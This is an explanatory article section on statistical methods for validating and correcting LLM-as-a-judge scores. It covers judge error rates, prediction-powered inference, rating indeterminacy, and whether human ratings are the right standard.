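A project that compares two chatbots may want to collect human ratings for only one of them and reuse the correction for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can make the better system look worse. For right-or-wrong scores, the usual correction uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

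true share right = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose chatbot A gets 60% of its answers right and chatbot B gets 65% right. The judge rejects 80% of each chatbot's wrong answers. It accepts 80% of A's right answers but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B explains them in an unusual way.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 60% | 65% |
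| Judge accepts | 56% | 52.5% |
| Estimate using the judge's error rates for A | 60% | 54% |
| Estimate using separate error rates | 60% | 65% |

With shared error rates, B appears 6 points worse, although it is actually 5 points better. More AI ratings would only make this wrong result look more certain.

The formula divides by Youden's J, which magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler measured J for two judges on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. On biology, Gemma 4 31B had a J of .18 when it judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and .53 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. At .18, a 1-point error in the share of answers accepted becomes an error of more than 5 points in the estimate. In one of the biology comparisons, reusing the error rates reversed the result with apparent confidence. The estimates were more reliable on math, where J differed much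 less between the two systems. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference with separate human ratings for each system avoided most of these problems, so it is safer to have people rate some work from every system in the comparison.

Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for a single system too. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it is more precise in large samples than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. For right-or-wrong scores, the version with the best weight is as precise as their theoretically optimal method. On longer scales, a flexible curve that predicts the human score from the AI score can be more precise than a single weight, because the relationship between the two scores may not be a straight line.

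Other refinements concern which pieces people should rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses AI scores to supplement human ratings and collects more human ratings where the AI scores predict them poorly. Suppose half of the replies are short and half are long, and human scores typically differ from the AI prediction by 1 point on short replies and 3 points on long ones. With 100 human ratings, 25 on short replies and 75 on long ones give the same precision as 125 split evenly. The analyst corrects the AI scores for each kind of reply separately and then combines the results in their true proportions, so the uneven split doesn't break the rule about representative samples.

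Most of these methods assume that the choice of what to rate doesn't depend on earlier human ratings. Rankings of AI models often break this assumption, because organizers use the results so far to decide which two models people compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to this case.

The same arithmetic works if the reference scores come from a stronger AI model instead of people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses GPT-5 as the reference for GPT-4.1 nano, a judge that costs about a sixteenth as much. With GPT-5 scoring only 5% of the work, the method ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. This procedure uses no human ratings, and its estimates can be only as good as GPT-5's judgment.

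### Do people and AI judges find the same work hard?

Cong and colleagues tested whether AI judges have trouble scoring the same pieces that people do. If they did, it would be reasonable to let them score everything and treat their errors as ordinary disagreement. The study used 17 open models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already scored the same summaries.

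Cong and colleagues fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the human and AI scores. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. The researchers also measured how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, as the average distance between the raters' actual scores and the scores the model predicted. The human and AI values for this difficulty correlated at only .15.

Keeping only the better raters, namely the experts and the seven AI models with at least 7 billion parameters, raised the rank correlation for quality to .69 but did not improve the correlation for hardness, which was .09. People and AI judges can therefore agree fairly well about which summaries are good and still find different summaries hard to judge.

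| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

"Hard" here means above the median for that group of raters. The small models seem to have had the most trouble checking facts against an article, while people had the most trouble judging coherence.

Some summaries may count as hard only because their quality is uneven across criteria, since the Rasch model gives each summary one quality for all four. If a well-written summary contains an invented fact, every rater may give it a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency. The predicted scores would lie in between, so the summary would count as hard even though the raters agreed and were right. The hardness measure is also noisy because there are only eight human raters, and this noise lowers its correlation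 with anything else.

Predicting which cases are easy for people but hard for AI judges would help in deciding which work to send to people. Cong and colleagues tried to do this using simple features such as length and the number of digits. Given one case of this kind and one other, they would pick the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to rely on, but it could help direct human ratings in a design like Kim's.

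### Criteria that allow several scores

Comparing an AI judge's scores with people's scores assumes that each person's score shows what that person thinks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a criterion is vague enough for one person to consider several scores correct. For example, a reader might think an essay deserves a 7 or an 8, depending on how much originality should count. The rating form allows only one score, so the reader picks one.

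This loses information that no amount of further rating can restore. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% say that it isn't. At least two situations would produce these figures:

| What raters think | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 10% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 60% | 30% |
| Both are reasonable, and raters pick one at random | 0% | 60% |
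| Raters who accept "toxic" as reasonable | 40% | 70% |

A website that removes comments if at least half of raters could reasonably call them toxic would keep this one in the first situation and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can identify what raters think only if the instructions specify how to rate every comment for which both answers are reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option.

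An AI judge may accept the same answers as people do but pick differently when forced to choose one, which would make it look worse than it is. Another judge could match people's forced choices while disagreeing with them about which answers are acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that validation with forced choices could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version of the study, Mistral Small ranked best of eight judges on toxicity when raters could accept several answers, but second to last with forced choices.

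These results rest partly on assumptions about the human raters. The existing data contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which someone who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. The gap between the methods widened as that rate increased. They could measure the rate directly for the AI judges, and on the fluency of summaries it ranged from .10 to .53. This is good evidence that AI judges differ in how they choose when either answer seems acceptable, but it doesn't show how often people would accept either answer.

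Raters can mark every score they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. On a ten-point scale, an AI score of 8 would then count as agreement with someone who considers 7 and 8 equally defensible. To limit the extra work, a project can collect both a single score and all reasonable scores for only a subset of pieces. In the study, 100 such pieces were enough to recover most of the benefit. But marking all reasonable scores may take people longer, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales.

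### Are people the right standard?

Every test so far takes people's scores as the target. The best argument against this is that the people a project can hire are often inconsistent or less expert than the AI judge. Suppose one person's scores have a reliability of .6, meaning that two people's scores correlate at .6. A judge that measured the latent quality perfectly would correlate at only √.6 = .77 with either person. All of its disagreements with them would come from human error, but a validation study would count them against the judge. Training the judge to agree more closely with people could make it repeat the mistakes they share.

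Human ratings are sometimes a weak standard. The original raters in Popov's translation study missed most of the errors that professionals later marked, so an AI judge that noticed them would have looked too strict. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, argue that AI systems' increasingly sophisticated answers require stronger judges, while existing tests of judges focus mainly on human preferences. A crowd worker's preference for the more confident of two proofs doesn't show which one is valid.

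Consistency is a limited argument for using AI judges. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) finds that AI judges give the same work different scores on repeated runs. Averaging several runs removes much of this variation, and rerunning an AI judge costs far less than reconvening a human panel. But a judge can still be consistently too harsh or too lenient, as the differences in severity among Sunkavalli's twelve judges show.

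Some qualities, however, exist only in people's responses. If patients find an explanation confusing, it is confusing for them, and an AI judge that rates it as clear is wrong about those patients. The same is true of whether a joke is funny or a conversation was enjoyable. For these qualities, a more capable judge predicts the intended audience's responses more accurately, which can only be checked against responses from that audience. Expert ratings may also be the wrong standard, since a doctor can easily misjudge what a patient will understand.

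The other strong argument for keeping human raters is that AI judges share some errors, which adding more AI judges cannot remove. Prediction-powered inference can correct the average score for these errors, but only because people score part of the work. If AI scores are the standard, shared errors cannot be detected from the data.

Shared errors do the most damage when a system becomes better than its judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can then reverse the ranking completely. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other systems by comparing their answers with its own. System X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and System Y gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge gives X 95 and Y 85, although X's true score is 85 and Y's is 95, because it marks them wrong whenever they correctly answer a question it missed.

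| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 85 | 95 |
| Right answers that match the judge's | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 15 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 95 | 85 |

The better system loses points on every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. This is a serious objection to using current models as the standard for future ones, but it applies equally to people. Human answers with the same 20 mistakes would also reverse the ranking. Dorner and colleagues state that their results cover poorly instructed crowd workers.

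An AI judge could justifiably serve as the standard if it predicted the verdict of an independent expert panel better than a single expert does. No published study of current models seems to have shown this for open-ended work. The Cambridge study of psychology essays has no second, more careful set of human marks, so it is impossible to tell how many of the mismatches in degree class were the models' mistakes. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, favors human evaluation for open-ended tasks, although it tried only one AI judge. It also notes that a new expert panel would give different numbers, and that adding later models to the benchmark becomes steadily harder as the organizers lose access to the original experts.

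A variant of Calderon's test suits projects that can afford only one expert. The expert scores a small sample, and the test compares how closely the AI judge and ordinary human raters match those scores. If the AI judge matches them more closely, it is the better substitute for the expert, even if it agrees poorly with the ordinary raters. The test treats the expert's scores as correct, so it works best for criteria where the expert can check the facts.

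Setting a separate standard for each criterion resolves much of the dispute. For the accuracy of a medical answer, the standard should be the evidence, or the judgment of specialists with time to look it up. If an AI judge matches that standard better than the available raters do, it should replace them. For the clarity of the same answer, the standard should be patients' judgment. A single overall score mixes accuracy and clarity, so when patients and the AI judge disagree, it is unclear whether the judge missed what patients need or the patients missed an error.
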